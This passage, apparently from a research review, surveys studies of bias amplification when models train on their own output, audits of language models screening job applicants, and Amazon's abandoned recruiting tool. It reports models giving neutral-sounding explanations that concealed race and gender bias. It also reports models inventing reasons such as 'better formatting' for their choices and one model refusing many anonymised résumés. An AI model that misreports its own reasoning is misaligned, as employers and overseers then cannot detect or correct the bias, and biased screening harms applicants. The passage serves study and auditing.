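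The feedback loop increased the bias, but the first model added 20 of the 25 to 27 points before any feedback. The bound was uninformative here because twice δ is 40 points, which would take the share past 100%. In a test where half the pictures showed dogs and the initial errors were much smaller, the share labelled "dog" rose by only 0.8 points with 80% model labels and 0.3 points with 50%.

Taori and Hashimoto also had GPT-2, a language model from 2019, complete sentences from web text, some of it toxic. The model supplied 80% of the new examples in each round. They counted quotation marks as a rough measure of repetition, because repetitive outputs tended to contain many of them.

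| Measure and method of choosing words | Human text | First model | Last model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic completions, nucleus sampling | 23% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Toxic completions, beam search | 23% | 14.5% | 11.5% |
| Quotation marks per text, nucleus sampling | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Quotation marks per text, beam search | 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.7 |

Nucleus sampling picks each token at random from the more probable ones, in proportion to their probabilities. Beam search compares several continuations and returns the one with the highest overall probability. Sampling roughly preserves the proportions a model has learned, but beam search can distort them, just as picking the most probable token every time did in the surgeon stories.

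Their example is a set of photos of women in health care, two thirds of them nurses and the rest doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. A model that always picks the more likely label labels them all nurses. If it labels half of the next dataset, the share labeled as nurses rises from 67% to 83%. A model that samples labels in proportion to their probability keeps the share at 67%.

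According to the paper's introduction, toxicity amplifies, but in the experiment it fell with beam search and stayed the same with sampling. The difference from human text did grow with beam search. Training the model for five times as many steps, so that it overfitted its data, cut the final number of quotation marks from 5.7 to 0.8. The extra training also made the text less coherent and raised the memorisation rate from 11% to 25%.

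### Political slant in GPT-2

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Amplification*, used GPT-2 to test whether political slant grows in the same way. They trained it on 1,518 American news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then produced a synthetic version of each article by predicting the next 64 tokens after the title and after each 64-token block of the original. They trained the next model on these synthetic articles and repeated the process for ten rounds.

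A classifier trained on other articles from the same collection labelled the slant of each model's output. The first model, trained on the balanced human articles, produced output that was 53.7% right-leaning. That share peaked at 67.6% in the sixth round and then levelled off. The centrist share stayed at about 35%, so right-leaning articles mostly replaced left-leaning ones.

This is clear amplification compared with the human articles, a third of which were right-leaning. But Wang and colleagues used deterministic generation, which removes the random sampling that kept Taori and Hashimoto's loop steady. The generated text was also poor. The first model's version of an article about Donald Trump and immigration keeps repeating "You are going to do it humanely", and by the tenth round the output was largely incoherent. A classifier trained on human journalism may not measure the slant of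 such text reliably.

The researchers tried three remedies. Overfitting, a method borrowed from Taori and Hashimoto, slowed the drift at first but failed in later rounds and made the text worse. The other two reduced the slant from the first model's right-leaning share of 53.7%. Including 10% of the human articles in every round brought the share to 41.9% by the end, and keeping all the earlier training data brought it to 42.7%.

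The paper still concludes that bias can grow when the text stays coherent. Its main experimental support is a second test, which began with centrist articles only. Even with 10% human text in every round, the centrist share of the output rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. Wang and colleagues count this as amplification, and it is, compared with the first model's output. But the human articles all came from centrist outlets, so the later models were moving closer to the original data. (They also report simulations in which bias grows without sampling error, the chance loss of rare cases that degrades models trained on their own output.)

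The paper, published in December 2025, used GPT-2, which was then six years old. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards and never went through post-training, which can reverse a bias, so we can't infer from its drift to the right whether a current model would drift, or in which direction.

### Loops with newer models

In experiments with newer but still small models, the direction of the drift depended on the human text. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) trained 20 generations of models on a growing pool of tweets by US senators and model-generated tweets. Each generation started from one of four base models, chosen at random. A moderate left lean in the human tweets grew, a moderate right lean reversed, and a strong lean in either direction shrank. This looks more like a pull towards a point slightly left of centre than the fixed push in the surgeon example.

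*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that growth is not inevitable. "Idempotent" means that repeating a step changes nothing further. The researchers gave Qwen3 and Llama 3 models traits such as misanthropy or superstitious optimism, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on each generation's output. When that output was documents, the setting closest to learning from the web, the trait grew by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in only 12 of 270 trials. In the others it stayed about the same or faded. When traits grew, the text usually deteriorated, in one case into strings of emojis.

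The exception was preference training, in which Roe and colleagues kept training the same model, each time rewarding its latest answers over those of the original model. Traits often grew while the text stayed fairly coherent, but restarting from the original model in each round mostly prevented the growth. The experiment shows what would happen if raters always preferred the newer answers, but not how common that preference is. The researchers also implanted the traits deliberately, and a bias learned from billions of web pages may behave differently.

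In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) studied gender and occupation by training Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 27,752 human biographies and then on biographies it had generated itself. The model wrote these either by continuing the opening of a real biography or by following three examples. The score below measures how much more often the model identifies the right profession for one sex than for the other. Because it averages squared gaps, the score is not in percentage points.

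| Round | Same model, real openings | Same model, examples | Fresh model, real openings | Fresh model, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 13.9 | 18.3 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 13.5 | 17.9 | 18.9 |

The gap widened in the first round in all four versions, while the model's general knowledge barely changed, which supports the paper's warning that bias can increase before other damage is obvious. The evidence for compounding is weaker, because much of the increase came in the first round and the later scores fluctuate. By the time the gap returned to 13.5 in the second column, the model was doing no better than guessing on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, so the return shouldn't be read as an improvement.

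### Bias inheritance

Developers also generate training text on purpose, often because they have too few human examples. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) use "bias inheritance" to mean that such text passes on and amplifies a model's biases. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on mixtures in which 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the examples were its own output. They designed most of their prompts to bring out particular kinds of bias, for example by asking the model to write as a woman of a certain age and culture.

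| Task | Change after adding generated text |
|---|---|
| Identifying a profession from a biography | More accurate for men, less accurate for women |
| Recommending a salary | Higher for both sexes, with a larger rise for men |
| Recommending whom to hire | More Spanish candidates, especially men, and fewer Arab ones |
| Detecting misogyny or homophobia | Less accurate |
| Detecting hate speech in general | Usually more accurate at shares of 10% and 20% |
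| Writing stories | More negative adjectives for Arab culture at 20% and 50%, fewer for Spanish culture |

Li and colleagues' plots show that the model was already more accurate on women's biographies, at roughly 85–87% against 80–82% for men's. A rise for men and a fall for women would therefore narrow the gap, although they describe the first result as a wider gap. The salary result is a clearer case of growing inequality because men's recommended salaries were higher to begin with.

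They also ran five rounds in which half the text was generated with a prompt that didn't mention gender. Recommended salaries rose for men and fell for women, even though Llama, given this prompt, had written more biographies of women than of men in five of the six professions. The number of women in the generated text alone would not have predicted the growing pay gap.

GPT-4o mini moved in the opposite direction from Llama. After Li and colleagues replaced half of its 89,600 human-written biographies with generated ones, it recommended lower salaries for men and higher ones for women, and it chose women for jobs more often. It had already favoured women in hiring, so that imbalance grew. Li and colleagues suggest that post-training for fairness explains the difference between the models, but they didn't test this.

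### The missing measurement

Nobody has yet published a measurement of this loop in the production training of a current model. Developers filter generated text and mix it with human text, and either step could change the result. A filter that removes repetitive pages might prevent much of the damage seen in GPT-2, while one that favours polished writing might keep the text that chatbots produce. Proskurina and colleagues say that filtering, among other things, could substantially change their findings, and Roe and colleagues leave open whether theirs hold at the scale of the leading developers.

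Developers may not know how much generated text their training data contains. *SynthSentry* (2026), which proposes a way to score this contamination, argues that they must presume any large crawl contains an unknown amount. The web also mixes the output of many models, and Dolezal and colleagues note that nobody knows whether the damage persists when models learn from each other's text instead of their own.

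A developer could test this by training two copies of a model on the same crawl, one with the generated pages left in and one with those pages replaced by human-written pages on the same subjects. If the first copy were more biased on the same prompts, that would show that models inherit bias from generated text. To show that the bias compounds, the developer would have to use each copy's output in another round of training and check whether the difference grew.

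## Testing language models that screen job applicants

Researchers test a language model's hiring decisions mainly with correspondence audits, in which they submit matched applications that differ only in a detail that suggests group membership, such as the applicant's name. Economists developed the method to study employers, who reply slowly and to few applicants. A language model answers every application within seconds, so audits of models can be much larger.

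### How a correspondence audit works

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran one of the largest such tests in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* They took about 6,000 real American postings for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of applicants for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black name. The names came from lists that economists had used in field experiments.

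Gao and colleagues had each model act as a hiring manager, reading one posting and one applicant at a time and answering "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. They set the temperature to zero, so that a model should always give the same answer, and asked each question only once. Researchers who sample answers at random need to repeat each question. If they show the model two applicants together, they also need to swap the order, because a model may favour whichever comes first. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had each model compare the same two applicants 20 times, ten times in each order.

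The callback gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the rates at which two groups are selected for interview. These counts are for GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023.

| Answers for the two applicants | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The same for both | 22,628 |
| Yes only for the White-named applicant | 953 |
| Yes only for the Black-named applicant | 443 |
| Total | 24,024 |

Pairs with the same answer cancel out, so the gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 points in favour of White names.

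If names made no difference, the 1,396 pairs with different answers should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they are from an even split:

(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) = 185.6.

This number would exceed 3.84 by chance only 5% of the time. The four pairs for each posting are not independent, so Gao and colleagues also resampled whole postings 2,000 times, which gave a 95% interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points. The bias is real, although the name made no difference in 94% of the pairs.

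Comparing two groups can miss a bias that affects both. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) therefore includes résumés with no name. Some models scored named résumés lower than nameless ones, for men and women alike, while others scored them higher.

### The human baseline

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) reported the best-known audit of employers, conducted in Boston and Chicago. Gao and colleagues report that about 9.7% of its applicants with White-sounding names received a callback, compared with 6.5% of those with Black-sounding names, a gap of 3.2 points. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) gives the gap in that study as 2.1 points. Gao and colleagues give it as 1.6, which they describe as adjusted for employer and occupation. GPT-3.5-turbo,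 with a gap of 2.12 points, therefore amplifies the human gap if the 1.6 figure is used and matches it if the 2.1 figure is used.

Ratios can give a very different impression from differences in percentage points. White-named applicants received 50% more callbacks than Black-named applicants in 2004, but GPT-3.5-turbo accepted them only about 2% more often. The model accepted 91% of all applicants, rejecting about 10% of Black-named applicants and 8% of White-named ones. That gap is only about two percentage points, but it means Black-named applicants were roughly a quarter more likely to be rejected.

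### Fourteen models from 2023 to 2026

Gao and colleagues gave the same pairs to 14 models, and tested 13 of them for gender gaps in a similar way. In the table, a positive gap means the model favoured White names or men, and a negative gap means it favoured Black names or women. A dagger marks gaps that could be due to chance once we allow for the number of models tested.

| Model | Release | Callback rate (race test) | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
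|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35† | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2024 (as published) | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | November 2024 | 52% | −0.16† | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 40% | −0.37† | −0.03† |
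| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | −0.16† | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | November 2025 | 58% | −0.40† | – |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14† | +0.11† |
| Gemma 4 31B | March 2026 | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18† |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

(The date for Claude Haiku 4.5 is probably a mistake, since Anthropic released that model in October 2025.)

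No model after GPT-3.5-turbo significantly favoured White names or men. Seven of the 13 newer models favoured Black names by more than chance would explain, including three of the four from 2026. The fourth, GPT-5.4-mini, showed no significant gap for race or gender.

The contrast between older and newer models depends on a single model from 2023. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first overcorrected for the bias in the training text and then moved towards neutrality. OpenAI's three small models fit this explanation, at +2.12, −0.61 and −0.14, but the rest of the panel doesn't. The four models from 2026 average −0.86, and the newest, GLM-5.1, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names.

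The paper also reports that models favouring Black names tend to favour women, which might suggest a common cause in training. That pattern comes almost entirely from GPT-3.5-turbo. Without that model, the published race and gender gaps have a correlation of about −0.07, effectively zero. The results for GPT-oss-120b also look odd, because it accepted 13% of applicants in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although the prompt was supposed to be the same.

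The size of a gap also depends on how many applicants a model accepts. Suppose a model's scores follow a bell curve and a White name adds a tenth of a standard deviation. The gap will be 4.0 percentage points if the model accepts half the applicants but 1.6 if it accepts 91%, because fewer applicants are near the cut-off. If their scores also follow a bell curve, a White name raised GPT-3.5-turbo's scores by about 0.13 standard deviations, and a Black name raised Llama 3.1 8B's by about 0.08. Llama has the larger gap in the table, but names probably had a larger effect on GPT-3.5-turbo's scores.

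### Whether post-training caused the reversal

Gao and colleagues think post-training explains the reversal, but they tested only finished models. Bone and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of ten open models. For each of 76 occupations, they generated ten vacancies with two applicants each, and varied one applicant's race, sex and age to create eight identities.

On average, post-training moved the race gap about 1.5 points towards Black applicants, but without Gemma 3 and Granite 4 the average shift was close to zero. Gemma 3's gap went from 7.1 points against Black applicants to 0.2, and Granite 4's went from 6.5 points against them to 1.0 in their favour. Post-training can evidently remove a bias against Black applicants, but it doesn't seem to be the general reason newer models favour them.

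The results for age were more consistent. Post-training moved the gap 3.6 points against older applicants on average, and eight of the ten models shifted in that direction. Granite 4 went from no gap to a gap of 10.0 points. Bone and colleagues examined intermediate versions of only one family, Olmo 3, where the bias came from supervised tuning. That stage also produced the largest improvement in choosing applicants whose skills and degrees suited the job.

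Those two results may be connected. The audit signalled age by changing the graduation date and left the rest of the profile alone, so an older applicant had the same job history as somebody who had graduated at least ten years later. A model that had become better at reading profiles might mark that down as slow progress. (In the experiment with ChatGPT's own résumés, older applicants scored higher, but they also had more experience.)

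Post-trained models also make more similar choices than base models, mainly because they respond to the same qualifications. Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that applicant less than half the time. The share of excluded applicants rose from 5.6% with base models to 17.3% with post-trained ones. With post-trained models, it was 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones. Discrimination by human employers varies widely between firms, so an applicant whom one firm rejects unfairly may do better at another. If firms use models that make similar choices, the same people could be rejected everywhere, even if no single model is more biased than a human recruiter.

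### Why other audits disagree

Other audits have found biases in both directions. Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers asked the models to do.

Wilson and Caliskan (2024) found a strong preference for White names, but they tested retrieval models, which rank résumés by how closely their text matches a job description. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that White names came out ahead in 85% of comparisons, and Keita and colleagues report that female names did so in only 11%. These percentages count how often a group came out ahead, however small the margin, so we can't compare them with a callback gap. Wilson and Caliskan's study is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows that a search tool can be biased before any chatbot reads the applications.

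An and colleagues (2025) had models score about 361,000 résumés. An earlier version, *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), describes how a GPT model gave each résumé a score from 0 to 100. Women scored higher than men, but Black men scored lower than otherwise identical White men. An audit that averaged over both sexes could miss the lower scores for Black men, because higher scores for Black women would offset them.

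Averages can hide other differences too. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 172,800 combinations of invented freelancers and projects. Whether a freelancer had a European or Arabic name barely changed the average score, but it changed how much the same skills and experience affected the score.

#### Realistic prompts

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, first ran a simple test, in which models told to avoid bias showed hardly any. They then added details an employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these additions, the models consistently favoured Black over White applicants and women over men, with gaps of up to 12 points.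 The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When asked to explain their decisions, the models gave neutral-sounding reasons that did not reveal the bias.

This is a reason to treat the small gaps in Gao and colleagues' table with caution, because their prompts named the firm but did not describe its culture or demand a top candidate. But the résumés in Karvonen and Marks's realistic test all came from information technology, so the 12-point gap may not be typical of other jobs.

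They also altered the internal numbers, called activations, of the open models. They averaged the activations for texts about each group and used the difference between the averages to find a direction, *u*, that tracks race or gender. They then moved each new activation *v* to the midpoint *b* between the two groups along that direction:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*.

Everything else about the activation stays the same. This change brought the gaps below 2.5 points, and usually below 1, after instructions against bias had failed. This is good evidence that the models were responding to race and gender rather than to an incidental feature of the prompt.

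#### Hiring and pay

A model can favour women in hiring and still offer them lower pay. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, attached different names or pronouns to 120 real résumés and gave them to seven models. Overall, the models were about 14% more likely to hire women than men and usually rated women as better qualified. But all except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less pay on average.

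Across all industries, the pay gap was under 3 cents on the dollar. The US pay gap was 16 cents in 2024, but that figure compares all full-time workers rather than people with identical résumés. The paper appeared in April 2026 but comes from a 2024 thesis, and the models it tested, such as LLaMA 2 and GPT-3.5, are out of date.

Keita and colleagues published a larger test of salary estimates in November 2026, though their five models, which include GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, are not recent either. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. They told each model to act as an ordinary recruiter and, separately, as a senior expert with fairness training. The male versions received higher salary estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1.0% to 2.8%.

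But the male and female versions differed in their descriptions as well as the name. The female version might describe an "understanding" professional and "people manager", while the matching male version described a "technical" professional and "technical lead". To separate the effect of the name from that of the description, Keita and colleagues took 300 of the résumés and swapped the descriptions between the male and female versions. The table shows how much each change raised the salary estimate, and a dagger again marks effects that could be due to chance.

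| Model | Male name, recruiter | Masculine description, recruiter | Male name, expert | Masculine description, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41%† | +1.03% | −0.19%† | +1.49% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +0.45%† | +1.51% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +1.99% | +1.68% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +0.47%† | +2.85% |

The masculine description raised the salary in all eight cases, and the male name, with its title and pronouns, raised it in four. Paying a technical lead more than a people manager may reflect a difference between the jobs rather than the applicant's sex. It would still disadvantage women if they more often describe themselves in the terms that bring lower salaries. The wording would then be a proxy, a permitted input that carries information about a protected trait.

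#### A test in Japan

Most audits use English and American résumés. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the preference for women extends to Japan, where women hold only about 11% of management posts. Five models scored 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format under 12 male and 12 female names. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. The preference was significant in four of the models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, but not in Llama 3.3 70B.

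This agrees with Rozado (2025), which reportedly found a preference for women in nearly all of the 22 models across 70 professions. The Japanese résumés were translated from anonymised ones in an existing English-language dataset, so the test changed the language and format more than the careers they described.

Telling the models to ignore gender made little difference. Removing the name eliminated nearly all of the bias, but GPT-4o refused to answer 42% of the time when a privacy filter had replaced the name with a placeholder.

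#### Real applicants with hidden names

Hiding applicants' names doesn't guarantee that a model will select racial groups at similar rates. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) ran nine language models on about 10,000 real applications with personal details removed. Depending on the model, the racial group with the lowest selection rate was selected 64% to 81% as often as the group with the highest. GPT-4o selected 77% of Asian applicants, 69% of White applicants, 66% of Black applicants and 59% of Native American applicants.

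Unlike the invented pairs, these applicants had different qualifications, so the figures can't show that a model treated equally qualified candidates differently. The researchers work for Eightfold, which sells hiring software, and they report that its own model had a better ratio, 96%, and predicted more accurately who got an interview or an offer. If employers had used Eightfold's scores to decide on interviews and offers, the accuracy comparison would automatically favour its model.

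### What a reversed gap means for amplification

GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names and men, as a model that simply copied historical discrimination would. Most newer models in these audits don't, at least when they decide whom to interview. This is strong evidence against the idea that a hiring model must reproduce the discrimination in its training text, let alone amplify it.

Whether the reversed gaps count as amplification depends on the baseline. GLM-5.1's 1.6-point gap is smaller than the human gap and runs in the opposite direction, so it does not amplify what employers do, but it is still an imbalance compared with equal treatment. The 12-point gap that Karvonen and Marks found also runs opposite to the human gap, but is several times as large. None of these audits measures the training text, so they can't show whether the models amplified or reduced the bias in it.

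A reversed gap and discrimination elsewhere in hiring affect different people, even if the two might roughly cancel out in the totals. Suppose a model favours Black applicants by two points and human interviewers favour White applicants by the same amount. A White applicant whom the model rejects gains nothing from an interviewer who would have preferred him, and a Black applicant whom the model accepts may still face that interviewer. The legal concept of disparate treatment also applies whichever group benefits.

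Human review may not correct either kind of bias. In an experiment by Wilson and colleagues (2025), 528 people screened résumés with help from a simulated AI. Kitahara and Yamaguchi report that these people followed moderately biased recommendations up to 90% of the time. Marin-Llobet and colleagues report that the participants chose candidates from whichever racial group the AI favoured.

### Dialect, colleges, job adverts and summaries

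Researchers test names more often than any other cue, and developers may have trained their models to handle names carefully. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested dialect instead and found that models assigned speakers of African American English to lower-status jobs.

That is the opposite of what most recent audits find with Black names. Post-training may have changed how models respond to obvious signs of race but not to dialect. The difference may also be due to the models' age, because the dialect study predates most of those in Gao and colleagues' table. An audit could separate these explanations by testing the same current model with both names and dialect. Dialect is rare in formal résumés, so the risk is greater where a model reads messages or interview transcripts. It may also be greater where a model compares candidates directly, since the gap between dialects in an earlier test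 grew when a model was given two tweets side by side.

A college can also reveal an applicant's race. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added membership in an alumni network from Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, or from Georgetown or Emory. The models still produced racial gaps. Altering the models' activations along the direction for race reduced the gaps considerably, which suggests that the models had inferred race from the college and were not responding only to its prestige or region.

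#### The wording of the advert

Kitahara and Yamaguchi, who work for the recruitment company Recruit, changed the job advert instead of the applicant. Six small open models rated how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate, from 1 to 10. When the advert used words such as "collaborative" and "supportive", women averaged 7.53 and men 7.11. With words such as "competitive" and "decisive", women averaged 6.72 and men 6.85. Women therefore went from 0.42 points ahead of men to 0.13 behind. Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe this change as a penalty for women, but most of it is the loss of an advantage.

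The results for race follow the same pattern. One set of adverts promised fair evaluation and welcomed under-represented candidates, while the other used phrases like "seamless cultural fit", which can be a polite way of excluding people.

| Candidate | Inclusive advert | "Cultural fit" advert | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | −1.00 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | −2.20 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | −1.97 |
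| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 | −1.57 |

Black candidates' scores fell the most, but even with the second kind of advert no minority group scored below White candidates. The prompts also stated each candidate's race, which a résumé seldom does, and asked how well the job suited the candidate. A low score could therefore be a prediction that the candidate would be unhappy at such a company.

#### Summaries for someone else to read

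Employers may also use one model to summarise applications for another model or a person to judge. For *Bias in the Tails* (2026), Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues collected nearly a million such summaries from four models, changing only the applicant's name. Each summary had three factual sentences and one evaluating the applicant's fit for the job. The factual sentences barely changed with the name. The evaluative sentence usually stayed similar too, but occasionally changed a lot.

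Two other runs of models then scored applicants from 1 to 10. The table shows how often the eight versions of one application received scores at least two points apart.

| What the judge read | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|
| The résumé | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| The evaluative sentence only | 14.0% | 20.6% |
| The full summary | 5.9% | 8.3% |

Judges who read the résumés consistently scored some racial groups higher than others. When judges read only the evaluative sentence, those group differences almost disappeared, but individual scores became much less stable. The second system would pass an audit that compared only group averages, even though changing an applicant's name could still change their score.

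Much of the instability is ordinary randomness. In 72–88% of the cases where a new name caused an unusually large change, rerunning the model with the same name did too. The full summary, the text an employer would normally read, was hardly less stable than the résumé, except in the tenth of cases where the evaluative sentence varied most. In that tenth, large disagreements over the full summary occurred in 15.2% of cases, compared with 7.2% for the résumé.

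### Biases with no source in the data

A model can also form a bias during the task. Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe research, apparently by Wu and colleagues (2025), in which models selected candidates from invented social groups. The groups were new, so the training text contained no stereotypes about them, and the researchers made sure the candidates were equally good. The models still came to favour some groups.

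This can happen if a model learns from its own past choices. Suppose 80% of workers from each of two groups, A and B, make good engineers. The model picks someone from A first, and that person does well, so it keeps picking people from A. It never gets evidence that workers from B are just as good, and its record seems to justify the preference.

Ordinary correspondence audits would miss a new bias of this kind because they treat every application as a separate request, with no information about how earlier hires turned out. To find it, an auditor would have to let the model make a series of hires and show it the results.

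### Whether the models choose qualified people

A model that chose applicants at random would pass all of these audits. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, therefore tested whether models can recognise the better candidate. They started with a résumé that met a job's requirements and made a second version by either removing one to three required qualifications or adding one to three preferred ones. One résumé in each pair had all the other's qualifications and at least one more, so the better candidate was clear. Nine models could choose either applicant or decline to choose.

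| Model | Chose the better applicant, one difference | Three differences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

The ranges reflect which of two models wrote the résumés. In most models, over 80% of the errors were refusals to choose, which do less harm if a person then looks at both applicants. Larger and newer models generally did better, so models released since then may make fewer mistakes. On real résumés posted to Reddit, the models' accuracy was about 9 percentage points lower on average.

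The test also included pairs of equally qualified candidates, where a model should decline to choose. For software engineering jobs, GPT-5 declined 98% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 18%. Some models justified their choices with differences that didn't exist, such as "better formatting". When Castleman and colleagues required a choice, the models generally picked White men least often, though GPT-5 selected all four groups at nearly equal rates.

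## What Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool shows

One of the most cited examples of AI bias in hiring is a tool that Amazon built for its own use and had abandoned by early 2017. Nearly everything the public knows about it comes from one Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which relied on five anonymous sources familiar with the project.

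According to these people, a team in Edinburgh began the work in 2014 and grew to about a dozen members. It aimed to build software that could crawl the web and find people worth recruiting. One source described the ideal as an engine that would take 100 résumés and pick the five people to hire. Some said the tool rated candidates from one to five stars. The team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained each to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. Those résumés covered ten years, and most came from men.

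By 2015, Amazon had realised that its ratings of candidates for software developer and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges, which the sources did not name. They gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants had, such as writing code. According to one source, the models favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the programs to treat the known terms as neutral, but the sources said this did not guarantee that the models wouldn't discriminate in other ways.

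### What Amazon confirmed

Amazon at first declined to discuss the tool and said only that it was committed to diversity and equality, according to Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), a copy of an early version of Dastin's report. Amazon then issued a one-sentence statement, which Reuters added to the report. A spokesperson went further in an email described in Vice's *Amazon Pulled the Plug on an AI Recruitment Tool That Was Biased*.

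| | Dastin's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Amazon noticed it by 2015 | Amazon discovered "the bias issue" in 2015, in Vice's paraphrase |
| Use | Recruiters looked at the recommendations but never relied on them alone | Trial and development only, and never independently; "never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates" |
| End | Results were almost random, and executives lost hope | The tool did not return strong enough candidates |

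Axios' *Amazon's AI recruiter favored men* (2018) treats Amazon's one-sentence statement as a denial that recruiters used the recommendations. Dastin notes that Amazon did not dispute that recruiters had looked at them. Both accounts could be true if recruiters saw the recommendations while searching for people to approach and Amazon doesn't count that as evaluating candidates. Nobody has published records that would settle the matter.

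Accounts differ less on why the project ended. Dastin's sources said that problems with the data led the models to recommend unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018) also reports that Amazon had many reasons, including the lack of strong candidates. The bias may have contributed, but it seems the tool would have failed without it too.

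The nearly random results are also hard to reconcile with the reported bias, because a tool that picked résumés purely at random would select women and men at the same rate. The sources may have meant that the results were random with respect to qualifications, or they may have been describing different models among the 500. Dastin's report doesn't make clear which.

### What later accounts get wrong

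Dastin reported that the tool gave lower ratings to graduates of two women's colleges, but reported no case in which Amazon rejected an applicant because of it. A low rating could have kept a recruiter from approaching a woman, but there is no evidence of how often that happened, if it did. Many writers nonetheless describe a finished product that turned women away. *Automating Discrimination*, a law review article, states that the algorithm "rejected" applicants who used the term "women" or had attended women's colleges. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) similarly describes a tool that "filtered out" graduates of such colleges.

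Later accounts also changed what the figure of 500 refers to. Gizmodo's *Amazon's Secret AI Hiring Tool Reportedly 'Penalized' Resumes With the Word 'Women's'* describes the 500 separate models for different jobs and places as "iterations", and *Automating Discrimination* describes them as "attempts". Gizmodo's version makes it sound as though Amazon tried 500 times to remove the bias.

Other accounts get the dates wrong. Goodman (2018) wrote in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* that Amazon cancelled the project after a year, and Silicon Republic reported that the team disbanded in 2015. Amazon noticed the bias in 2015, but the team continued for more than a year afterwards. Privacy International's title, *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*, counts the whole development period as use. The headline of *Amazon Reportedly Killed an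 AI Recruitment System* (Meyer, 2018) attributes the project's end to the bias alone, although the article also mentions the random recommendations.

### How a model can penalise women without knowing anyone's sex

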